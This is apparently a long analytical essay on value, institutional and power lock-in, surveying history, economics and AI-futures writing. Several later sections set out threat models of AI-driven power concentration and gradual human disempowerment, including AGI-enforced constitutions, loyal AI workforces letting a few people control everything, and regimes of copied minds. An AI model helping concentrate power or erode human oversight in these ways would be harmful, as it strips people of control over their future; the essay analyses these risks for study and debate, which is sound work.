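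Enough evidence can change the mind of even an extremely stubborn believer. Suppose he starts with odds of a million to one that his religion is true, then comes across independent findings that are each ten times as likely if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each finding divides his odds by ten. After six findings he is at even odds, and after nine he thinks it a thousand to one that his religion is false. No amount of evidence will move the zealot, because he gives zero probability to being wrong, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

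Real stubborn people don't follow Bayes' rule this closely, and many would dismiss the first finding and avoid the other eight. Besides arguments, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list hunger and other biological conditions, ageing and social pressure as things that change people. The zealot could stay certain that God exists and still, at seventy, care much less about doing what God wants. To keep his aims, he would have to stop his preferences from changing as well as his beliefs.

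MacAskill gives the example of a follower who wants to obey a particular religious teacher and also wants never to lose that wish. The second wish gives him a reason never to edit out the first, which he might otherwise decide to do later. His conduct could still change a great deal, because he has locked in the procedure of doing whatever his teacher tells him. If the teacher became a pacifist, the follower would have to become one too.

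An institution could preserve its values even if its followers were open to persuasion, as long as it kept them from hearing arguments that would change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that even an incoherent set of values might remain stable if those in charge prevented progress in philosophy.

Fanatics may not be the only people who edit themselves. MacAskill expects that communities might press their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views the community regards as racist or communist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that believers could modify their children's beliefs as well as their own. A single zealot, however committed, does not amount to global value lock-in, which would require zealots with similar values to hold all the power for a very long time.

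### Measuring the diversity of ideas

A writer at Crooked Timber complains that MacAskill calls present-day society malleable without offering any measure of this. Qiu and colleagues, who modelled how a language model and its users could reinforce each other's false beliefs, have tried to measure something close to it by examining whether people who talk to chatbots begin to bring up a narrower range of ideas.

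Qiu and colleagues took their data from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They removed conversations that looked automated, then used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts and pick out the 2.5 per cent most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad clusters nearer the root.

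Lineage diversity measures how unrelated the concepts in users' messages are. For each pair of concepts, one finds the smallest cluster that contains both and divides the size of the whole tree, *N*, by the size of that cluster. The result is larger when the two concepts are more closely related. If *R* is the average result over all pairs, the diversity is 1 − log *R* / log *N*, which equals 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

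In a tree of a million concepts, for example, the score is 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of a thousand. But the average gives great weight to exact repeats. If one concept accounts for a tenth of all mentions and everything else is unrelated, two random draws will both land on that concept 1 per cent of the time, which is enough to lower the score to about 0.33. An election that many users asked about could therefore lower the score sharply, even if their other questions were just as varied as before.

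The results were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences should change gradually. The trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for factors such as language and date. All six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

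Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops happened. They want randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

Whatever caused the drops, the study doesn't measure value lock-in as defined here. Its concepts are topics people mentioned, not values they hold. Someone who defends abortion and someone who condemns it both add "abortion" to the data, so a divided town could score lower on diversity than a town where everyone agrees but talks about many subjects. Most chatbot users also have little power, and a narrowing over one year is weak evidence about the next fifty. Qiu and colleagues treat a loss of diversity as an early sign of lock-in rather than lock-in itself.

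Their simulation comes closer to measuring values, because it scores where people stand on a question. They gave 100 simulated people opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. A simulated expert then repeatedly summarised the group's opinions and passed the summary back as its own view. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated people were copies of a small language model with instructions on how far to trust the expert. To study value lock-in in a real society, researchers would need a comparable score for the people who hold power, based on what they do as well as what they say. They would also need some reason to expect that those people's successors would score the same.

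## Institutional lock-in: the written rule, the rule in use and the function

An institution can change while its written rules stay the same. A government can keep every clause of a constitution but stop obeying them, or obey them all in a country that has changed so much that the clauses no longer have the same effect. Institutions look easier to track than values because many are written down, but checking the text would not reveal either change.

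In a well-known 1990 definition, the economist Douglass North called institutions "the rules of the game in society", with firms, parties and trade unions as the players. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, quotes North and offers his own definition, "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions". This covers language, money, law and table manners. It also covers organisations, since a firm has rules about who belongs to it, who is in charge and who answers to whom. North told Hodgson in letters that he treated organisations as single players only to simplify the analysis of whole economies, though many readers thought he had left them out of his definition.

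The word "established" excludes laws that people widely ignore, which Hodgson does not count as rules at all. By that standard, Alabama's ban on interracial marriage had probably stopped being an institution well before voters deleted it in 2000. But an institution is more than what people are doing at a given moment. The British monarchy still exists when the whole royal family is asleep, because its powers remain. Those powers can fade if nobody uses them. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and it is doubtful that one still could.

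A claim that an institution is locked in could be about its text, its practice, its function or the organisation that applies it. For a speed limit, the text is the number in the traffic code, and the practice is the speed above which the police actually stop people. The function is the difference the limit makes, such as fewer deaths or more income for the town, whether or not anyone intended it. The organisation is the police force. If every car could brake by itself in time, drivers might go on obeying the same limit, and the same police enforcing it, long after it had stopped saving lives.

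### How a rule can last while its effect changes

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) begins with the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament. The chamber began to take shape in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth it was a hereditary assembly at the centre of politics. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it, but successive governments instead cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members in 1999. By 2006 a chamber that had protected aristocratic interests had become a significant defender of civil liberties. The organisation survived, but its rules and function changed greatly. Even its survival may not have been locked in, since a well-informed observer in 1911 would hardly have thought it nearly certain when a party committed to abolition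 was on the rise.

Mahoney and Thelen sort gradual changes of this kind into four modes. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones, sometimes slowly. China's markets, for example, grew in competition with state planning. In the 1980s the government let state firms sell whatever they made beyond their quotas at market prices, and a growing share of the economy moved to the market. Central planning was clearly not locked in. China still publishes five-year plans, but they no longer determine what most factories make.

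Layering adds new rules to old ones. Social democrats across Europe have stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary pensions alongside. Conservatives hope the balance will gradually shift towards the voluntary schemes. The existence of a public pension may well be locked in for some decades, but the share of retirement income it provides can still change.

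In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect. As Japan's population moved to the cities after the Second World War, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party neglected to reallocate seats in the Diet, the national parliament, to match. By the election of 1972, a vote in the most favoured district counted almost five times as much as one in the least favoured. The allocation was hard to change while the party that gained from it held power, but a coalition that had ousted the Liberal Democrats replaced the electoral system in 1994. The function of giving citizens an equal say had begun to erode long before then.

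Conversion means putting existing rules to a new use. The YMCA, for example, started with a mainly religious mission. As society became more secular, new leaders gradually turned it into a broad community organisation. Its name and organisation lasted, but whoever came to run it could change its mission.

Rome is a much larger case of conversion. After Octavian, later called Augustus, defeated his last rival in 31 BC, he kept the offices of the Republic. Two consuls still took office each year, the Senate still met, and Augustus claimed in his account of his career that he had no more official power than his colleagues in each office. But he commanded most of the legions, and he held the powers of a tribune, including the veto, without being one. The consulship had once stopped any one man from ruling for long, because two men shared it and gave it up after a year. Under Augustus it became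 largely an honour. The title may have been locked in, since Rome and then Constantinople went on appointing consuls until AD 541, more than five centuries after the Republic and the consulship's limit on personal rule had ended.

How an institution is likely to change depends partly on who can block change. Mahoney and Thelen argue that powerful opponents of change can stop reformers from repealing a rule or deliberately reinterpreting it, so reformers turn to layering or drift. A veto does little to prevent drift, because somebody must act to keep an old rule effective in a new situation, and a veto can only stop people from acting. Making a text harder to amend can therefore make the institution less likely to keep its function.

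### Formal and functional entrenchment

Lawyers call a political arrangement entrenched when something makes it harder to change than it otherwise would be. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish two ways of achieving this. Formal entrenchment uses legal rules about how to make changes. An amendment to the US Constitution, for instance, normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Functional entrenchment works through costs and political support. Suppose a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park, but its successors could repeal any ban it passed. It can replace the concrete paths with gravel. Later legislatures could still let cyclists back in, but they would have to pay for new paths.

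Congress could abolish Social Security, the US public pension, by an ordinary vote. Older Americans were not a powerful political group before the programme began in 1935, but it gave them benefits to defend and the resources to organise. Franklin Roosevelt, who created it, boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, and the tax deduction on mortgage interest each gained a large group of defenders in much the same way, though nobody seems to have planned it.

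Functional entrenchment can be stronger than formal entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs cite the legal scholar Ernest Young, who predicted in 2007 that Congress was less likely to abolish or fundamentally alter the promise of Social Security over the next ten years than the courts were to drop established constitutional rights, such as the right to an abortion. Social Security still pays pensions, but the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to an abortion in 2022, five years after Young's ten-year period, without a constitutional amendment.

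Supporters protect what matters to them, which may not be what the designers intended. Mahoney and Thelen describe Alan Jacobs's research on why Roosevelt funded Social Security from workers' contributions. Roosevelt wanted to stop populist politicians from expanding the programme recklessly. Decades later, the same rule was still in place, but it now made it harder for conservatives to cut the programme.

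Entrenchment differs from lock-in. Levinson and Sachs don't count the law against murder as entrenched, because today's majority would happily pass it again. For the same reason, they wouldn't count Social Security as entrenched if it had lasted only because voters went on liking it. It would still meet the working definition of lock-in, as long as the United States could easily have ended up without such a programme and is now very unlikely to lose it. A law can also be entrenched without being locked in. Raising the vote needed for repeal from 50 to 55 per cent entrenches a law a little, but its opponents might still win the next election by enough to repeal it.

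Levinson and Sachs end up doubting that entrenchment has clear boundaries. Nearly every decision, from starting a war to building schools, changes the options later governments have. MacAskill similarly complains that there is no clear line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence.

### Institutions that undermine themselves

A programme can create problems as well as supporters. Greif and Laitin (2004) point out in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* that public pensions tend to lengthen lives and give people less reason to have children who will support them in old age. With more pensioners and fewer workers, the scheme becomes a worse deal, yet more voters have an interest in keeping it. To judge whether an institution will last, we need to know which of its side effects matter to the people who keep it going.

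Greif and Laitin start from game theory, where an institution is self-enforcing if each person does best by going along with it, given that the others do. Whether this holds depends on conditions such as wealth, military strength and threats from outside. The institution itself slowly changes some of these conditions, which Greif and Laitin call quasi-parameters, while people carry on behaving as before. The institution reinforces itself if these changes widen the range of situations in which people would still go along, but undermines itself and will eventually fail if they narrow it.

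Their main example of failure is medieval Genoa. From about 1096 the leading clans governed the city through elected consuls. The two strongest clans each wanted to rule alone, but each feared the other's soldiers. Cooperation made Genoa rich, which made control of it more valuable. From 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa was trying to regain control of northern Italy, and this threat kept the clans together. Genoa had been peaceful before 1154 without an outside threat, but when civil wars in Germany drew Frederick away in 1164, the city fell into a long civil war.

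An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an attack gives a clan a one in four chance of winning the city. The clan loses 10 by fighting, or 20 when an emperor is ready to take advantage.

| Period | Value of controlling Genoa | Expected winnings | Cost of fighting | Net gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1154 | 20 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 1154 to 1164 | 60 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
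| After 1164 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The clans had equally good reason to keep the peace in the first two periods, so their behaviour would not have revealed a problem. But by the second period the peace had come to depend on the emperor.

In 1194 a new emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans into a settlement. Each year the city would hire an outsider, the podestà, who brought his own soldiers and collected his pay at the end of his term. If one clan tried to take over, he would side with the others, because a clan that controlled the city would have no reason to pay him. The arrangement kept order for a while. But the clans went on fortifying their houses, recruiting followers and teaching their children to avenge insults, and eventually no podestà could keep the balance between them. Venice spread the gains from power more evenly among its clans, so growing wealth gave them more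 reason to protect the system.

On the working definition, Genoa's settlement was not locked in over the course of a century, even if no clan could have gained by breaking it in 1200. This is much easier to see in hindsight, though. Mahoney and Thelen object that the theory doesn't tell us in advance which conditions an institution will end up changing, and anyone who predicts that an institution will last forever has the same difficulty.

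### A constitution enforced by AGI

The podestà was paid and served for a year. MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution would have a more durable guardian. In his Forethought essay, a single power dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely, which it could do in four steps.

First, developers train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in their Forethought paper that the system could spend a long time discussing how the rules apply to unusual cases with the people whose wishes it will carry out. They think this is easier than the general problem of making AI do what its makers intend. The system would need only roughly human ability, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant power could keep less carefully built rivals from operating. But if the training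 went wrong, the remaining steps would preserve the mistake.

The AGI could enforce the constitution by running the country itself. Alternatively, the builders could design every military and police machine to obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines and refer disputes to the AGI. They would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no local disaster could destroy them all.

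In the last step, the keepers of the systems that do the daily work start up the original AGI and consult it when a dispute arises or those systems may have drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tentatively favour a central interpreter if the goal is complicated. The other systems then only need to predict the interpreter's answers, and consult it when unsure, rather than interpret the constitution themselves. Because one interpreter could be a single point of failure, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several that settle their differences before anybody acts.

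If all this worked, the copies would preserve the text along with a detailed record of what its drafters meant. Enforcement would keep practice in line with the text, closing the gap between a rule and its application, which is where Mahoney and Thelen expect gradual change to begin. An ambitious general could not do what Augustus did, because the army would obey the constitution rather than him. Nor would the constitution need beneficiaries, such as pensioners, to lobby for it. Of the organisations, the AGI would last, but parliaments and courts would last only if the constitution required them.

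Preserving a rule's text may not preserve its function. Suppose the Japanese had given an AGI their election law in 1950. If its goal were to enforce the allocation of seats as written, it would have guaranteed that rural votes counted for more and more. If its goal were to keep votes equal, it would have moved seats to the cities, which would have changed the text. When text and function conflict, an enforcer can preserve only one of them, so the drafters have to choose which in advance.

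Consulting the original can also produce conflicting or outdated answers. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, the founders in MacAskill's comparison, both helped to draft the US Constitution in 1787, but four years later they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to charter the national bank that Hamilton had proposed. Madison thought it did not. In 1816, as president, he signed the charter of a second bank, having decided that long acceptance had settled the question. Reloading would always bring back the younger Madison, who had not yet seen the bank at work. A single AGI would avoid such disagreements only because somebody had decided during its training whose reading should prevail.

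Some questions will never have occurred to the drafters. For example, a constitution written before anyone can copy a human mind might give every adult one vote. If a thousand digital copies of one woman ask to vote a century later, the original AGI would first have to learn what these copies are. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that different summaries of a complex case could lead it to different judgements. They propose giving several copies of the AGI different briefings and having them discuss the case. This should make the ruling less arbitrary, but it can't recover an opinion that the drafters never held. The ruling would be a new rule, and it could decide every later election. It might already be implicit in the AGI's training, in that the same system with the same briefings would always rule the same way, but the drafters would then have settled the matter without knowing it.

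A cautious institution could try to avoid such questions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might choose a poor but safe option whenever its interpreters can't agree. At the extreme, it could halt technological and social change so that its interpreters never faced a case its founders hadn't considered. That could keep the text, practice, function and organisation fixed for a very long time. But if it stopped progress too early, it would be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

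## Power lock-in: persons, lineages, groups and shares

Power lock-in concerns who is able to decide what happens, and in what shares, though theorists disagree about what that ability consists of. An AGI could enforce a constitution for centuries without settling who governs under it, because a constitution that requires free elections may let power change hands every few years. But if the constitution reserves the throne for one family, enforcing it also keeps that family in charge.

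### Power over others and power to achieve ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) distinguishes power over other people from power to achieve one's ends. The sociologist Max Weber defined power in the first sense, as the probability that someone can carry out his own will "despite resistance". The political scientist Robert Dahl did too, saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes used the second, broader sense, defining a person's power as his present means of getting what he wants later. Some philosophers treat power over people as one kind of power to achieve ends, the capacity to impose one's will. Others, including Hanna Pitkin, think the two concepts are fundamentally different.

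The distinction matters because everyone's power to achieve their own ends can grow at the same time. A subject of a rich dictatorship might live longer and travel further than any lord in Tokugawa Japan, yet be unable to remove a government minister. Power lock-in is about decisions that affect other people, so the dictator's control can be locked in while everyone gets healthier and richer.

The political theorist Steven Lukes calls power "a potentiality, not an actuality", so a ruler still has it in a century when nobody challenges him. This makes power hard to observe. Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by checking whose preferences won when people openly disagreed about important decisions. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep a complaint from reaching a vote. Lukes also counted the ability to shape what people want as a form of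 power.

A case in MacAskill's Forethought essay shows why Lukes's addition is needed. MacAskill thinks a dictator with advanced technology probably wouldn't have to watch his subjects, because he could design them to endorse him. Such a dictator never makes anyone do what they wouldn't otherwise do, so on Dahl's definition he seems to have no power over them. But he still decides what they do, because he chose what they would want.

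### Whose power stays fixed

A claim that power is locked in may be about a person, a family, a party or class, an office, or a division of power among several holders. Any of these can last while the others change.

| What lasted | Example | What changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Fidel Castro, who ran Cuba from 1959 to 2006 | His title, from prime minister to president |
| A family | The Tokugawa, shoguns from 1603 to 1867 | The shogun, fourteen times |
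| A party | Mexico's ruling party, which held the presidency from 1929 to 2000 | The president, who could not be re-elected |
| An office | The papacy | The popes, who came from many families and countries |
| Shares | Switzerland's government, whose seven seats four parties split 2, 2, 2 and 1 from 1959 to 2003 | The ministers |

All of these except the papacy came to an end, so the table shows persistence and not necessarily lock-in.

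Whether a family has kept its power can depend on how the family is defined. The main Tokugawa line, which descended from the second shogun, ended in 1716 when the seventh shogun died aged six. The eighth shogun came from a branch descended from another of the founder's sons. The family had therefore kept power if it is defined as the founder's descendants, but had lost it after about a century if it is defined as the second shogun's descendants.

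Parties are even less fixed, because they can replace all their members and most of their aims. Mexico's ruling party nationalised the oil industry in 1938 and was still in power in 1990, by which time it was selling off state companies.

### Concentrated and dispersed power

Concentration describes the division of power at a given moment, while lock-in depends on how likely that division is to last. Napoleon, for example, controlled most of continental Europe in 1811 but was in exile on Elba three years later.

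The idea of a share of power is open to objection. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that power is a relation between people, not something they own in larger or smaller amounts, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Voting illustrates the difficulty. If a parliament has 100 seats, a law needs 51 votes, and each party votes as a block, then a party with 51 seats can pass any law alone, and the other parties can pass none without it.

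| Seats of parties A, B and C | Who can pass a law |
|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | Any two parties together |
| 34, 33, 33 | Any two parties together |
| 51, 47, 2 | A alone |

Party C has the same power in the first two rows, even though 31 seats end up with it in the second. Only two seats change hands between the first row and the third, yet A can then decide everything. A locked-in division of seats, money or weapons is therefore good evidence of power lock-in only if we also know how those things affect decisions.

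Young also denied that domination requires concentrated power. She thought power in modern industrial societies was widely dispersed, yet domination still shaped how people relate to each other. Marriage under English common law is an older example. For centuries a husband controlled most of his wife's property, until Parliament began to change the law in 1870. Millions of husbands each held a little power, and the arrangement lasted through many changes of king and government.

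MacAskill's example of dispersed power is the settlement of space. Suppose a thousand groups each claim an equal number of star systems, and technology makes a star system much easier to defend than to conquer. Each group could keep its 0.1 per cent indefinitely. Some might trade or give away their holdings, but the final division would still depend heavily on the initial one. A first-come, first-served rule would benefit the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. A stable balance between rivals can also be power lock-in, for example if treaties enforced by AGI fixed the shares of several countries.

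### Rulers who do not die

Stalin's death in March 1953 ended his personal rule and changed a good deal of policy, but the Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years, until 1991. His colleagues executed Lavrenty Beria, who had run his secret police, before the end of 1953, and Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin to a party congress in 1956.

MacAskill imagines a government made up of copies of Stalin, which could be uploads of his mind or AGIs trained to imitate his personality very closely. Neither kind would age, and there would be no succession to fight over. The copies carrying out orders would be as committed as the one giving them. The real Stalin had around a million people killed between 1936 and 1938 to eliminate opposition to him in the party and civil society. MacAskill thinks a regime of copies could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

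Copying a dictator probably matters more than making him immortal. Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would gain only four more years in power if he didn't age, which suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons. A Stalin who never aged would still have needed human generals and policemen, and any of them could have turned on him. Putting copies of himself in those jobs would remove that danger only if the copies trusted one another. Stalin was deeply suspicious of his lieutenants and wanted to be in charge himself, so ten thousand copies of him might each want to give the orders. To avoid this, he would have to edit the copies, or they would have to care more about the regime than about their own place in it.

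It is also unclear whether rule by copies of Stalin would be one person's power or a party's. The copies would start out identical, but one that spent fifty years running the army would have different memories and friends from one that ran the railways. If they drifted apart, political conflict could return within the government.

Immortality also changes a ruler's motives. MacAskill points out that an immortal ruler can want to keep the social order simply because he will go on enjoying it, even if there is no cause he wants to outlive him.

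Yet MacAskill accepts that even a world dictatorship wouldn't make one particular future certain, because the dictator might reflect at length on his values or later give up power. Rulers have sometimes given up power. Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 with the wide powers Francisco Franco had left him, and three years later a new constitution, which he supported, made his role largely ceremonial.

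MacAskill doubts that a world dictator would follow this example. People often improve their moral views because others make them defend those views, and a dictator could avoid ever hearing an opposing argument. The people most likely to become world dictator are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. And a dictator who did step down would still have chosen when to do so and who received his power, so his rise would have affected everything that followed.

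Under the working definition, a ruler's power may not be locked in even if nobody can remove her. If there is an even chance that she will hold free elections within a century, a well-informed observer can't be confident that her rule will last that long. Another ruler might be certain to stay in office but change her mind every few decades about how to use her power, so her power would be locked in while her subjects' future could still go many different ways.

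### Losing power to nobody in particular

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its power without any person or AI system trying to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why large social systems serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. The researchers think an even more important reason is that economies, states and cultures can't run without people. Workers have received around 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it, so firms mostly make what people want. States need taxpayers, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

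AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to rivals that let faster, cheaper AI systems decide, and an army that kept humans in charge might lose a war. As wages fell, people would have less influence as buyers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, as is already true of some countries that live on oil revenue.

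Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens rely on it for their income even though it no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People stay rich, or become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people control 99 per cent of an economy and AI-run businesses control 1 per cent. If the human part grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI part by 10 per cent, after a century people are seven times as rich but control only about 5 per cent of the economy. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

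The paper describes the loss of influence as potentially "effectively irreversible", because people would also lose the means of undoing it. A strike achieves nothing when nobody needs workers, and an automated police force might stop an uprising before it began. This argument is strong for the last stage of the process but much weaker for earlier stages, when people still own most things and soldiers are still human. Kulveit and colleagues leave the point of no return as a question for research, and they believe that people can still intervene. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and armies still needed people, people would keep much of their leverage.

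It isn't clear who would hold the power humanity had lost. Perhaps nobody would under Weber's definition, since a market has no will to carry out. Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, which is closer to Hobbes's idea of power. The result could still be power lock-in under the working definition, because humanity's share would stay close to zero even if the AI systems and organisations making the decisions kept changing.

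In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, the researcher Rose Hadshar described a scenario in which people lose power and a few are left firmly in charge. Some companies and governments acquire AI workforces equivalent to millions of people working around the clock. They gain control by turning public opinion against their opponents and making deals, without needing robot armies. Loyal AI systems replace employees inside these organisations, so a handful of people at the top can direct everything.

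In this story, Americans still vote, but the parties use AI systems from large technology companies to help pick their candidates, and the systems favour people who approve of the companies' actions. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidate who promises the most generous payments wins. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investments. Dahl's method might reveal no problem, because the voters get what they voted for, but Bachrach and Baratz would ask why the important questions never came up.

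Hadshar's central reason is that people now have labour to sell, and nobody can confiscate it. Launching a coup or running Amazon takes the cooperation of thousands of people. If AI did the work instead, a small group could carry out plans that most people would find abhorrent.

Qureshi objected that the Nazi and Soviet regimes both fell. Hadshar replied that rival powers had conquered one and outcompeted the other, whereas a single world power would have no rivals. Her story is more convincing about how power could become concentrated than about whether it would stay concentrated. Almost everyone, including some of today's elite, would lose out and so have a reason to resist. Hadshar herself thinks AI tools might help the majority coordinate and become more powerful than ever.

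### Families that outlast regimes

Nobody can test these scenarios yet, but economists have measured how long families keep an advantage. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, used a 1427 tax survey of about 10,000 households in Florence to work out how much people with each surname typically earned and owned. They then looked for the same surnames in the city's 2011 tax records and matched about 800, covering 52,000 taxpayers.

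Barone and Mocetti found an elasticity of about 0.04, which means that where ancestors earned 10 per cent more, people with their surname now earn about 0.4 per cent more. Someone whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 would earn about 5 per cent more today than someone whose ancestors were at the 10th. For wealth, the gap is 12 per cent. They also found signs of a "glass floor", since descendants of the top third were less likely to fall into the bottom third. People were also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths if more of their ancestors had been in the same profession.

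The effect is small, but it is surprising that it has survived at all. Six centuries is about twenty generations, so if parents passed on half of any advantage to their children and nothing else mattered, only about a millionth of it would be left. To leave 4 per cent, each generation would have to pass on about 85 per cent. Barone and Mocetti's explanation is that social mobility in Florence was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may matter as well as parents.

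The weak point is the matching of families across the two dates by surname, since two people called Rossi need not be related and a family may have moved to Florence long after 1427. Such errors should mostly make the estimate too low, and it did rise slightly when Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare or distinctively Florentine surnames. They also shuffled the surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. Families who died out or left the city don't appear in the modern records. Barone and Mocetti's checks suggest that this made little difference, but can't rule out a larger effect.

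None of Florence's many rulers over this period tried as hard to abolish inherited advantage as the Chinese Communists did. *Persistence through Revolutions*, by Alesina, Seror and colleagues, combines archives with modern surveys and census data to study the revolution of the 1950s and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. Both aimed to stop families from passing on wealth and education, and in the short run they largely succeeded. Yet the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite now earn 17 per cent more than people from other households.

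Elite families may keep their status under a new regime by adapting to what it rewards. Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, studied China after the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century. Regions that suffered more destruction did worse for a long time, but elite families kept their status. Families more exposed to the violence seem to have turned towards careers in the civil service, which recruited by examination, and taught their children to do the same.

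Persistent advantage is much weaker than power lock-in. Many people with formerly rich surnames are poor even if the group earns 5 per cent more on average, and that lead does not give any of them political control of Florence. The Medici dominated the city for most of three centuries, but their rule ended in 1737 when the last grand duke died without an heir. Less famous families kept their small lead in earnings. In China, the descendants of the old elite regained an income advantage under the party that had overthrown their grandparents, but not the power to govern.

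Wealth can buy power, but until now the wealthy have had to find people willing and able to do what they wanted. Hadshar expects AI to loosen that limit, because anyone with enough money and computing hardware could run more copies of a system. If she is right, inherited wealth would help families hold on to power far more effectively than it did in Florence.

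## When rules and real power come apart

Slavery in the American South ended in 1865, and five years later the Fifteenth Amendment forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. The planters had formally lost their workforce and much of their hold on government, but they kept wages low, used vagrancy laws and violence to stop Black workers from leaving for better jobs, and helped to drive Black voters off the rolls. Although the amendment remained in force, the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

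De jure power is the power that rules assign, such as a vote or a veto. De facto power comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. The amendment gave freed men de jure power, but the planters still had land, money and guns, and could still organise.

Latin America has many similar cases. Acemoglu (2009), in *Marshall Lectures 1*, notes that the Dominican Republic had 15 constitutions between 1844 and 1896. Across Spanish America, the encomienda, a grant of Indigenous people's labour and tribute, gave way to the hacienda, a large estate with workers attached to it. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, argue that a convincing theory of persistence has to explain how economic life can stay much the same while particular laws and constitutions keep changing.

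### A contest between landowners and workers

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) answer this question with a mathematical model in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*. The model is part of the work on how institutions last and change that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described when it awarded them and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize.

The model has a small elite and a much larger group of citizens. Suppose the elite are ten landowners and the citizens are 10,000 workers, each able to produce 1 unit a year. In a competitive labour market, workers keep everything they produce and landowners get nothing. Under labour repression, landowners force wages down. Suppose this wastes a tenth of the output and leaves workers with 60 per cent of the rest. Each worker's income falls from 1 unit to 0.54, while each landowner's rises from 0 to 360. The workers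 lose 4,600 units in total, which is 1,000 more than the 3,600 the landowners gain.

Each year begins with the political system chosen the year before, either democracy or non-democracy. Each person decides how much to spend on their own group's de facto power, for instance on lobbying, bribes, control of a political party or armed men. Chance then determines how well the workers organise that year. The group with more total power chooses that year's labour market and the next year's political system. Landowners always choose repression and non-democracy if they win, while workers always choose a competitive labour market and democracy.

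In the model, only the landowners spend anything. A worker who paid for a campaign would bear the whole cost and get back 0.46 a year if it succeeded, while a landowner would get back 360. The workers' power comes from their numbers, which sometimes let them organise and which count for more when they can vote. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca on the older idea that an organised minority can dominate an unorganised majority.

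Each landowner keeps spending until one more unit would raise the chance of winning by just enough to pay for itself. What the landowners stand to gain by winning is the same in a democracy as in a non-democracy, because the winner chooses next year's system either way. So they aim for the same chance of winning in both. When the workers have the vote, that chance costs more:

θ(D) = θ(N) + η / (φ*M*)

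Here each landowner spends θ(D) in a democracy and θ(N) in a non-democracy. Democracy gives the workers extra power η. One unit of spending buys φ units of power, and there are *M* landowners.

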